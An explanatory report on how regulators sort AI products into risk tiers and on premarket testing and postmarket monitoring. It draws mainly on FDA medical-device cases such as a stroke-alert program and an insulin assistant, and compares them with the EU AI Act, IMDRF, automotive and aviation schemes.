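# Risk tiers, premarket testing and postmarket monitoring for AI in safety-critical uses

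## What does it mean to regulate AI by risk tier?

Under risk-tier regulation, a regulator sorts products that can hurt people into tiers according to how bad a failure could be and how likely it is, and asks for more evidence and closer oversight in the higher tiers. Many products in the upper tiers undergo a premarket review, in which the regulator or an independent body examines the evidence before anyone may sell or use the product. After release, postmarket monitoring collects and analyses data on how the product performs and what harm it does. Governments have regulated medical devices this way for fifty years, and lawmakers have begun to apply the same scheme to artificial intelligence. The practice is most developed in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025 (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*).

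### A stroke alert, from classification to recall

One of those devices is Viz.ai's ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery. The FDA noted when it authorized the software that faster treatment may limit the damage. When a hospital takes a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels, ContaCT receives a copy, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye reaches. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold, the software sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. A radiologist still reads the scan as usual, whether or not the software sends an alert.

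Under US law any new kind of device starts in the highest of three classes, whatever its risk, and stays there until the FDA moves it. In September 2017 Viz.ai asked the FDA for De Novo classification, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent. In February 2018 the FDA put the software in class II, the middle tier, with conditions written for this type of device. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists five ways such software could do harm. It could miss a blockage and delay care, or raise an alert that pushes other patients' scans down the queue. Staff could feed it scans from patients or scanners it was not meant for. It could break down. Doctors could also treat its alert as a diagnosis. The FDA required performance testing and detailed labelling to guard against each of the five.

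Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage, and compared its alerts with the judgement of neuroradiologists. The results are in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *DEN170073* reproduces. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that a system flags, was 87.8%, so the software missed about 12 out of 100 patients with a blockage. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom a system correctly leaves alone, was 89.6%, so about 10 out of 100 patients without a blockage set off a false alarm.

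A doctor cannot judge from those two figures alone how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how common blockages are among the patients scanned. In the test, half the scans had a blockage, and nearly nine in ten alerts were right. If a hospital scanned 1,000 people and 100 had a blockage, the same software would catch 88 of them and raise about 94 false alarms among the other 900. More than half of its alerts would then be wrong.

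Viz.ai also compared the speed of its alert with that of the usual phone call. In 44 correctly flagged cases where the call time was recorded, the alert took about 7 minutes on average and the call about 59. The FDA acknowledged that this subset might be biased but judged the gap too large for bias to explain.

Once released, ContaCT became a predicate, an earlier device to which later applicants compare their own. Makers of similar products could now seek 510(k) clearance by showing that their device was substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists 65 510(k) clearances for this type of triage software, from about twenty makers.

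In April 2022, four years after the release, the FDA wrote to health care providers about the whole group of products. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know what the software was for. In the letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA reminded providers that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage and that some products cover only certain arteries. It warned that doctors who relied on the software for diagnosis could miss strokes, and that patients could be injured or die.

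The strongest step after release is a recall, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product already in use. RecallCheck's *NAEOTOM Alpha Software applications* shows that in December 2025 Siemens began to remove three brain-scan applications from certain CT scanners because the applications had no 510(k) clearance. Siemens started the recall itself, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026*. Neither record mentions a malfunction.

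The parties in this story appear in almost every scheme of this kind. The developer declares what the product is for, produces the evidence and corrects faults. The user, here a hospital and its doctors, decides what to do when an alert arrives. The regulator sets the tier, judges the evidence and can act later if things go wrong. Some schemes add an independent assessor, which is outside both the company and the government and checks products against the rules. European device law relies heavily on these assessors, but they have a smaller part in the United States. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices, of which 437 were of a kind that an accredited outside reviewer may assess in place of the FDA.

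### Risk depends on the use

In this field, risk means the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines it similarly, and Viz.ai's hazard analysis rated each hazard for both severity and likelihood. Suppose a hospital group runs 10,000 scans a year through a system that fails dangerously on one scan in 1,000. Those ten failures would harm ten patients a year if nobody checked the results, but only one if staff caught nine of them.

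So a model's risk depends on how it is used as well as on its error rate. As Viz.ai described ContaCT, a missed blockage leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, because the radiologist reads the scan anyway. The FDA agreed. But a hospital short of radiologists might read only the flagged scans promptly and leave the rest for the next day. The software would still miss 12 blockages in 100, but those 12 patients would now wait while brain tissue died.

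This is why tiers usually apply to a system's intended use (the purpose, users and setting its developer declares) and seldom to the underlying model. The declared use can also determine whether a system is reviewed at all. Sandalow and colleagues explain that a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but the same program could count as a medical device once it suggests a diagnosis.

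One weakness of this arrangement is that neither the developer who writes the intended use nor the regulator who approves it is present when a tired doctor glances at a phone, sees no alert and moves on. The 2018 decision on ContaCT rested on an assumption about how people would behave, and by 2022 the FDA had reason to doubt it. How much harm followed is unclear, since the agency's letter gives no count of misuse or injuries. Some developers also avoid explicit medical claims so that their tools escape review, Sandalow and colleagues report, and consumers may not realise that the FDA has not reviewed them.

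A use is safety-critical when a failure in it can kill or seriously injure someone. Steering a car and setting an insulin dose are safety-critical, while scheduling appointments mostly isn't. It matters a great deal whether a person has the time and information to catch an error before it does harm. The top class in US device law reflects a similar idea, covering devices that support or sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The same product can be safety-critical in one use and not in another. The stroke alert, for example, gives the radiologist a second check when used as labelled, but becomes safety-critical if it replaces the radiologist.

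### Why sort products at all

The case for risk tiers is that review takes staff time and money, so regulators should look most closely at the products that could do the most harm. Regulators have few reviewers. FDA staffing in September 2025 was nearly 15% below its 2023 level, according to Sandalow and colleagues, while AI products kept arriving. Some developers have dropped promising tools, citing the cost and complexity of authorisation, and patients lose out if a useful product reaches them late. A regulator that examined a tongue depressor as closely as a pacemaker would use scarce staff time to prevent almost no harm.

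That reasoning holds only if the regulator can tell in advance which products are dangerous. A product placed in too low a tier gets less scrutiny than it needs. US law therefore also considers how much the regulator knows about a device. According to the FDA (2025), a device belongs in class II when the agency knows enough to write specific conditions that would make the device reasonably safe and effective, and in class III when it does not know enough and the stakes are high. Developers of class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding US route. A device can thus move down a tier because people have learned more about it, even if the device itself is no safer.

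### What testing catches and what monitoring catches

If review is expensive, a regulator might let products be released sooner and have them monitored more carefully. The FDA had to rule on almost this proposal. In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked it to let makers that already held a clearance for one such product release others without a new 510(k), provided they monitored them in use. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, estimates that AI now assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks, and blames regulation for the gap between the need and the use of AI.

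On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review. One of the agency's standard tests for waiving review is whether users would notice a dangerous change in the device before it hurt anyone, or whether such a change would add little risk. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice because they see the images too. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency disagreed. When software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell a true finding from a false alarm without a biopsy. If nobody learns the right answer at the time, the error goes unnoticed and monitoring has little data to draw on.

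The FDA also reported that, for one type of radiology software, it had put every application it eventually cleared over several years on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of those applicants already had a similar product authorised. The agency is vouching for its own work here, and a hold can result from a missing analysis as easily as from a bad algorithm. Still, this record counts against the claim that a maker with one clearance can be left to test the next product alone. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, also argued that review "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients", in comments quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption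 request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of postmarket monitoring among the agency's reasons for the denial.

Testing before release can stop a poor product before it hurts anyone, by checking it against cases where the right answer is known. But it covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Viz.ai's 300 scans came from two sites, and the protocol excluded scans with metal artefacts, missing slices or badly timed dye. A test of that size will probably miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand scans. It also doesn't show what doctors will do with the alerts, or whether patients recover better. Evidence on patient outcomes is thin across the field. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals and found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission.

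Monitoring catches some problems that the tests don't cover, especially misuse. Of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study, makers had recalled 43 by August 2024. Problems with how people used the device were reported for 12 of those 43, software faults for 11, and faulty output for 10. These problems did not necessarily cause the recalls.

Drift can also be detected only with data from actual use, because it happens after premarket testing. It is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer, that can lower its performance. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and a stroke program that used to miss 12 blockages in 100 might begin to miss 20. Or the scanner might stay the same but specialists might start treating clots in smaller arteries, so that scans the software was right to pass over last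 year now count as misses.

Relying on monitoring means that people may be hurt before anyone acts. In Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about fifteen months.

### Where the idea came from

The American version dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Before then, the FDA could generally act against a dangerous device only after it was on sale. The Amendments created the three classes and the rule that new kinds of device start in the highest-risk class. Under that rule, a piece of software written four decades later started in the same class as an artificial heart.

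Engineers in other fields had developed similar schemes. US nuclear rules from 1970 require quality controls in proportion to each component's importance to safety. The 1992 aviation software standard DO-178B has five levels, from code whose failure could bring down the aircraft to code whose failure would not affect safety, and requires more checks for more critical code. These schemes grade a part by its role in a larger machine that engineers know in detail. It is much easier to misgrade a product under device law, which relies on what the maker says the product is for.

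Later proposals applied the device model to AI. Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* made a general case for the analogy. In *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, considered premarket notification for limited-risk AI systems. It thought this could reduce harm but could also slow or discourage development. It was more favorable toward the FDA's database of adverse incidents, which it compared to the reporting system for aviation safety. The EU went furthest with the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on a list of high-risk ones.

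All of these schemes work best when a developer can state what a system is for. That is harder with generative AI, which produces new text or images and can serve many purposes. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how risk assessment, premarket evaluation and monitoring should apply to medical devices that use generative AI.

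## How is an AI system's risk ranked?

Before an AI system is released, a regulator can judge the severity of a possible harm far more easily than its likelihood. For example, an engineer can work out what ten times too much insulin would do to a patient. It is much harder to know how often a new program will recommend such a dose, because the best evidence would come from use that hasn't happened yet. Every scheme for ranking these systems counts severity, and the schemes differ mainly in how they handle likelihood. Some leave it out, while others replace it with something a reviewer can see in the design, such as how independently the system acts or whether a person could step in.

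### Ranking by consequence

Civil aviation comes closest to ranking risk by consequence alone. Before writing flight software, engineers work out what would happen if the function it serves failed, and they set the software's design assurance level accordingly. The five levels run from A, where failure would probably cause the loss of the aircraft, through B, C and D, for hazardous, major and minor effects, to E, where failure would not affect safety. The level does not depend on how likely the code is to contain a mistake, because engineers have no agreed way to assign software a failure rate.

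A component's level does not depend on its autonomy either. A display that pilots only read can be level A, like a computer that flies the aircraft, if a false reading could lead the crew to fly into the ground. But when two independent systems would both have to fail for the aircraft to be lost, aviation practice allows one of them a lower level.

The FDA's device classes depend on both how dangerous a device is and how much the agency knows about it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes classes I, II and III as low, moderate and high risk. In 2016 the FDA approved the first system that adjusts a patient's background insulin automatically, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, as a class III device. In December 2019 it put another automatic controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, in class II. An insulin overdose was still as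 dangerous as in 2016, but the agency now judged that it could specify what such a controller must do.

### Adding the person who could step in

Carmakers score each hazard on three variables under ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard for electronics: severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability is how hard it would be for the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm, with 3 the hardest. The standard sets out the result in a table, but adding the three scores gives the same answer. A total of 10 means automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

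If a lane-keeping system suddenly steered hard at motorway speed, the crash could kill (3). Cars spend much of their time on fast roads (4), and few drivers could react in time (3), so the hazard scores 10 in total and is level D. If the engineers limit the steering force so that almost any driver can hold the wheel against it, the controllability score falls to 1, which lowers the total to 8 and the level to B. The standard doesn't score autonomy itself, but removing the driver raises the hazard back to level D because nobody is there to correct the fault.

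In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a matrix that places stand-alone medical software in a category from I to IV based on two factors. The first is the state of the patient, which is critical when accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. The second is the significance of the information the software provides. Software may inform care by setting out options, drive care by guiding the next step, or treat or diagnose, which means that someone or something will act on the output at once or soon.

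| State of the patient | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

The significance side of the matrix measures how close the information is to an action, whoever carries the action out, so it is not a scale of autonomy, though it resembles one. A program that gives a nurse a dose to inject now and one that sends the dose straight to a pump can both count as treating. The forum did make one allowance for the user, which is that a serious situation counts as critical when lay people use the software without support from a professional.

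In August 2026 the FDA set out a two-axis grid for medical devices that use generative AI. One axis, activity, covers what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for the risk of future heart disease falls in the first position, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care falls in the second. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection therefore ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

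An answer shifts gradually from informing to directing as it becomes more specific and more personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes such an answer less directive.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, under which makers estimate the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, the activity axis stands in for probability. An autonomous system's mistakes are more likely to reach the patient because fewer people can catch them, even if it makes no more mistakes than a system that advises.

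That explains most of the grid, but two placements the FDA is considering don't fit. The agency may move software for patients up the consequence axis because patients are less able to check an output, and it may do the same with measurement functions, whose results even a professional often can't verify. But if the reader can't check a wrong blood sugar reading, harm becomes more likely, not more severe. If a developer arranges for a pharmacist to review every output, harm becomes less likely, and it isn't obvious how that safeguard would move the product back down an axis labelled consequence. In its comments to the agency, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked for the consequence axis to reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including any human reviewer.

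The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rates a system's autonomy separately from the consequences of its failure. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning describes three AI levels. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system works with a person as a team, and a level 3 system decides and acts with little or no human oversight. A developer's duties depend on both the AI level and the older assurance level, which reflects how serious a failure would be. A reviewer can therefore tell whether a demanding requirement comes from the severity of a failure or from the lack of anyone to catch it.

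### The EU AI Act's categories

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four categories, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. For limited-risk systems, it requires some transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems fall in the lowest category, for which the Act adds no new requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and has its own test, based on capability.

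A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but also CV-sorting software and credit scoring, where the danger is to people's rights and livelihoods.

The second route to high-risk status is through product safety law, and it matters more for machines that can injure people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The Act's ranking therefore depends on whether the older laws require that assessment. Aircraft and cars are a partial exception, because their AI can be classed as high-risk but the Act's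 duties apply to it only through later aviation and vehicle rules.

The high-risk category is large and has no levels within it. It includes both surgical robots and programs that rank job applicants, so the label alone shows little about how dangerous a system is.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both dates in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

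The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus only bought time.

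The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must now write matching rules into machinery law by August 2028. The change for medical devices was smaller. The Commission may switch off particular requirements where device law already protects people equally well. In December 2025 it had proposed going further by moving medical devices to the same part of Annex I that machinery has since joined (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025).

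A grace period for older products could matter more to patients than the new dates. A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An AI device that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the Act's high-risk duties for years, though device law would still apply. Because a significant design change would end this exemption, the developer has a reason to put off improvements.

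### An insulin assistant in three versions

The differences between the schemes are easier to see when they are applied to one product, such as an AI assistant that reads a patient's blood sugar data and adjusts their insulin dose. In this example, the patient needs about 20 units of background insulin a day. One morning the right dose is 22 units, but the assistant calculates 42. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death.

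In the first version, the assistant advises a clinician, who decides what to prescribe. In the second, it sends the dose to the patient, who takes it. In the third, it sets the dose on the patient's pump without anyone approving the change.

On the FDA grid, the first two versions have the same activity position because both produce information that directs an action, and the consequence is high in both. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency's examples place advice on adjusting background insulin high on the grid even though it is only information. The patient version may rank higher because patients are less able to check the advice. The third version is two positions further along the activity axis, at fully autonomous action.

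The IMDRF matrix separates the first two versions more sharply. Treating diabetes in a stable patient is probably a serious situation, and guiding a clinician's choice drives care, which gives category II. Once the patient uses the assistant without a professional, the situation counts as critical and the category is at least III. If the patient injects the recommended dose straight away, a reviewer could reasonably call that treating, and the result is category IV. The pump version is category IV as well. (The matrix applies to software that stands apart from the pump. Code that the pump needs in order to work at all is outside it.)

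The EU AI Act classes all three versions as high-risk. European device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, the second of its four classes, and requires an independent body to take part in assessing devices in that class or higher. The FDA's existing classes don't separate the three versions either, since the agency has put both insulin advice software and automatic controllers in class II.

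| Version | FDA grid | IMDRF category | EU AI Act | US device class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a clinician | Directs action, high consequence | II | High-risk | II |
| Advises a patient | Directs action, perhaps higher consequence | III or IV | High-risk | II |
| Acts alone | Fully autonomous, high consequence | IV | High-risk | II |

European device law puts closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and treat based on the result, in class III, its top class. The same system can be in the middle class under US device law.

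Which scheme ranks the versions correctly depends on how often clinicians and patients catch mistakes. Suppose ten of the assistant's 10,000 recommendations are dangerous. If clinicians catch nine of the ten and patients catch three, one patient is harmed when clinicians check the recommendations, seven when patients check them, and ten when the assistant acts alone. The largest increase in harm then comes from replacing the clinician's check with the patient's, as in the IMDRF matrix. If patients caught eight of the ten, two would be harmed instead of seven, and the largest increase would come when the assistant acts alone, as on the FDA's activity axis. A developer could measure how often patients catch mistakes, but a reviewer will often have to guess.

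The example also shows a limit of treating autonomy as a danger in itself. A pump controller can check blood sugar every few minutes and stop the insulin overnight, while a system that only gives advice would have to wait for someone to wake up. Autonomy removes a human check, but it can also let a system react to its own mistakes faster than a person would. A reviewer who looks at the activity axis alone accounts only for the lost human check.

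The direction of the error matters too. An overdose can kill within hours, while too small a dose usually does harm more slowly. Hall Render notes that the FDA is considering a similar issue with software that decides whether a patient needs urgent care, where harm can come from sending too few patients to hospital or too many. A single score for consequence would have to cover both errors, though how often they happen and whom they harm may be quite different.

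### Does complexity deserve its own place?

None of these schemes ranks systems by complexity, although people often give complexity as the reason AI needs special rules. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, cites an FDA document in which the agency asks makers to consider whether adding generative AI would raise a device's risk class. By contrast, Innolitics reads the August 2026 paper as saying that the evidence required depends on a product's position on the grid, not on whether it contains a language model.

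A complex design can help make a product high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because one of the two conditions for that status is that the product needs an outside assessor. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, advises lawmakers to match the assessment procedure to the complexity of a product's design as well as to its risk. Only simple, low-risk products are meant to rely on the maker's own assessment.

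Complexity covers several things, and they don't all bear on risk in the same way.

Opacity means that people can't see why a system produced an output. A clinician who can't see why the assistant chose 42 units is less likely to notice that it misread the patient's records, so the mistake is more likely to reach the patient. Opacity doesn't make mistakes more frequent, and an opaque program may make fewer than a simple rule. Developers face opacity too, because many products run on another company's foundation model. Hall Render points out that the maker of the device may know little about how that company trained or tested the model, which makes the maker less sure of its own risk estimates, whether or not the product is dangerous.

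Open-ended inputs mostly make the risk estimate less certain. Testers can cover the range of inputs fairly well for an insulin program that accepts three numbers from a form. For an assistant that accepts messages like "my sugar was fine except after the wedding on Sunday", tests cover only a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of what patients will type. Some of this uncertainty will turn out to be real danger, because patients will describe situations the developer never considered.

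Complexity in one part of a product matters much less if the developer designs it so that this part can't affect the dangerous decision. Innolitics describes a product from the company UpDoc that was cleared in December 2025 and puts a conversational layer around a fixed clinical protocol. The language model doesn't write the protocol, however strange the conversation gets.

A risk rating can go out of date after an AI system is released. The system may behave differently a year later because it has learned from new data or because a supplier has updated the underlying model. Even if the change is an improvement, the evidence the regulator examined was for an earlier version of the product than the one now in use.

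Interaction with other systems often directly increases the chance of harm. Suppose a patient's insulin pump and a separate phone app both detect high blood sugar, and each arranges a dose that would be correct on its own. Both products have worked as designed, but the patient gets twice the insulin needed. Long chains of actions pose a similar problem. If an AI agent carries out 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%, assuming that mistakes are independent and none are caught.

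Part of what people call complexity raises the likelihood of harm, so it belongs in the estimate of likelihood. Scoring it again on a separate axis would count it twice. The rest is uncertainty, and it is less clear how a regulator should handle that.

Suppose two insulin programs each have an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 doses. The first is simple, and its makers are confident of the figure. The second is opaque, with a 90% chance that its true rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is about 1 in 1,100. Over a million doses, the first program would fail about 100 times. The second would fail either about 10 times or about 910 times, which also averages about 100 when weighted by those chances. A regulator that cares only about expected harm has no reason to put the second program in a higher tier.

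The regulator does have a reason to ask for more evidence about the opaque program. It would learn little from further tests of the simple program, but tests of the opaque one could show which of the two possibilities is true and, if it is the bad one, help prevent most of 900 failures. Uncertainty therefore seems a better reason to require more testing within a tier than to assign a higher tier. The FDA does roughly this when it places high-stakes devices that it doesn't yet understand in class III.

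Uncertainty might justify a higher tier by itself in one case, when many products run on the same foundation model. A regulator that authorises twenty unrelated products can expect good and bad surprises partly to cancel out. If all twenty share a foundation model, they may all turn out badly at once, leaving hospitals with no unaffected product to switch to.

A rule such as "generative AI goes up one tier" would be easy to apply, and a regulator could prefer it because nobody will separate likelihood from uncertainty this neatly in practice. But the rule would also give a developer a reason to choose a simple program that makes more mistakes over a complicated one that makes fewer.

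### Wording, ageing and the missing map

Because most tiers depend on intended use, a developer can try to get a lower one by changing how it describes that use. The insulin assistant's developer might say it will "display trends that users may wish to discuss with their care team" when in practice everyone injects the dose it shows. The FDA places a product on the grid by judging what its output does. Crowell & Moring expects the agency to consider substance and context, and advises companies to check whether a product sold as purely informational could count as directing action.

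EU law has also used a test that gives the developer's wording less weight. Before the Omnibus amended the definition, an AI system could be a safety component if its provider meant it to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of an AI system that tunes a household gas boiler for efficiency. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, whatever its provider calls it. The draft notes that the provider has much less control over the outcome under the failure test, since the assessor looks at the design and the ways it can fail.

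The Omnibus has since narrowed the definition. According to its recitals, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. The recitals tie a safety function to the purpose that the provider determines, and exclude systems meant only for things like user assistance, convenience or better performance. This gives companies more certainty, but it also gives more weight to the provider's own description, and the boiler example shows the risk of a mistake there.

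Ranking by substance has its own drawback, since it relies on people's judgement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among many other businesses, agrees that a disclaimer shouldn't lower a product's position on the FDA grid, but objects that the agency has said only what doesn't count. Two companies might place similar products differently, and two reviewers might disagree about both. The Chamber also warns that if a small difference in position brings a large difference in duties, companies will design products to qualify for the lighter duties rather than to reduce risk. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. That seems right, and the insulin assistant would be a good first example because the schemes rank it so differently.

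Risk categories can also become outdated. When the IMDRF published its matrix, a program usually produced one kind of output, so a reviewer could decide once whether it informed care or drove it. A chatbot can do both in one conversation, for example by first explaining what insulin does and later telling the patient how much to take. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern that such systems may become more directive as a conversation goes on. The agency is considering assessing them over realistic conversations, which would let a reviewer rank a system by the most dangerous thing it is likely to do instead of the first thing it does.

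Lists of uses probably become outdated faster than general criteria. The EU added its ninth prohibition, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, only two years after it passed the Act, because "nudification" apps had spread since then. Lawmakers can update a list, but here they did so after many people had already been harmed. Old categories can also be too strict. The FDA kept automatic insulin controllers in a higher risk class until it had enough experience with them to move them down.

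It is also unclear how the FDA grid relates to Classes I to III. Covington lists this as an open question, along with what evidence each region of the grid would require and which generative AI functions count as medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to keep the grid out of classification altogether. It argues that Congress has already set out how a device gets its class and its route to market, and that a grid that decided these in practice would be a new classification system that Congress had not enacted.

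One reply is that a product's class could decide its regulatory route, while its position on the grid could decide how much evidence it needs. This would be an improvement for the insulin assistant, because all three versions are now in class II and the grid would separate them. It would also rely heavily on a document that has no legal force. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

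Formal rules could be some way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime the agency made policy case by case, through the products it authorised. If it does the same again, the developer of an automatic insulin controller will know that its product is in class II and near the top corner of the grid, but will have to ask the FDA what the grid position adds to the class II requirements.

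## What must a developer show before release?

In the United States, the evidence a developer needs depends heavily on whether a similar device is already on sale. If so, the developer usually has to show only that the new device is as safe and effective as the existing one. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on such a comparison, which for the riskiest devices means running clinical studies.

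### Three routes to the American market

Most class I devices and some class II devices need no premarket review, though their makers must still register, follow manufacturing quality rules and report injuries. Nearly every other device takes one of three routes to market.

An applicant for 510(k) clearance chooses a predicate and compares its own device with it. The FDA reviewer first checks whether the two have the same intended use. If they don't, the application fails. If they do, the reviewer decides whether any difference in technology raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new stroke alert might use a neural network where ContaCT measures the length of a dye-filled artery, but for both devices the safety question is how often the software misses a blockage or raises a false alarm, which the applicant can answer with test results. Software that also chose a clot-dissolving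 drug would have a different intended use and would need another route. If the comparison, test results and labelling satisfy the reviewer, the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent and the company can sell it.

A company whose device has no predicate can ask for De Novo classification, directly or after the FDA has turned down its 510(k). It submits test results and a list of the risks, with the measure that controls each one. The reviewer decides whether the rules for all devices, plus any special conditions for this type, would make the device reasonably safe and effective. If so, the FDA writes those conditions into a new regulation, which also binds later products of the same type. IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image, took this route in April 2018. The company had tested it on 900 patients at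 ten primary care sites.

For premarket approval (PMA), the applicant submits study protocols, safety and effectiveness results, and a record of complications from its own clinical investigations. For the first device of a kind, the FDA also consults an outside panel that meets in public. The reviewer then decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, without comparing it to an older device. A rival can't use the approved device as a predicate and has to submit its own evidence. By law, the fee for a 510(k) is 4.5% of the standard PMA fee, and the fee for a De Novo request is 30%.

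Almost all AI devices authorized by the FDA take the cheapest route, 510(k) clearance. In *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, Laurent (2026) sorted the 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list on 5 September 2026 by submission number and counted 1,553 510(k) clearances (96.2%), 40 De Novo classifications and 21 premarket approvals. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because it finds devices by looking for AI terms in their public summaries. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 clearances, 36 De Novo classifications and 16 premarket approvals in July 2025. The list grew by 367 devices in about fourteen months, and all but nine came through 510(k).

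### Who does the checking in Europe

In the EU, which has no predicate-based route, a maker must show through a conformity assessment that its product meets the legal requirements. The product's class determines whether the maker may do the assessment alone.

Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the maker of an ordinary class I device assesses it, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must audit the maker's quality system and examine the technical files for a sample of the maker's class IIa and IIb devices and for every class III device. National authorities appoint the notified bodies, but the maker chooses one and pays it. Little medical AI can stay in class I, and software can be placed in class III if a wrong decision could kill.

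The AI Act mostly relies on these arrangements. Once its high-risk duties start, the notified body that assesses a medical device will check the AI requirements in the same procedure. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including AI safety components in water and electricity supply, the provider does its own assessment. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do so only if they have followed official technical standards in full, and most of those standards don't exist yet.

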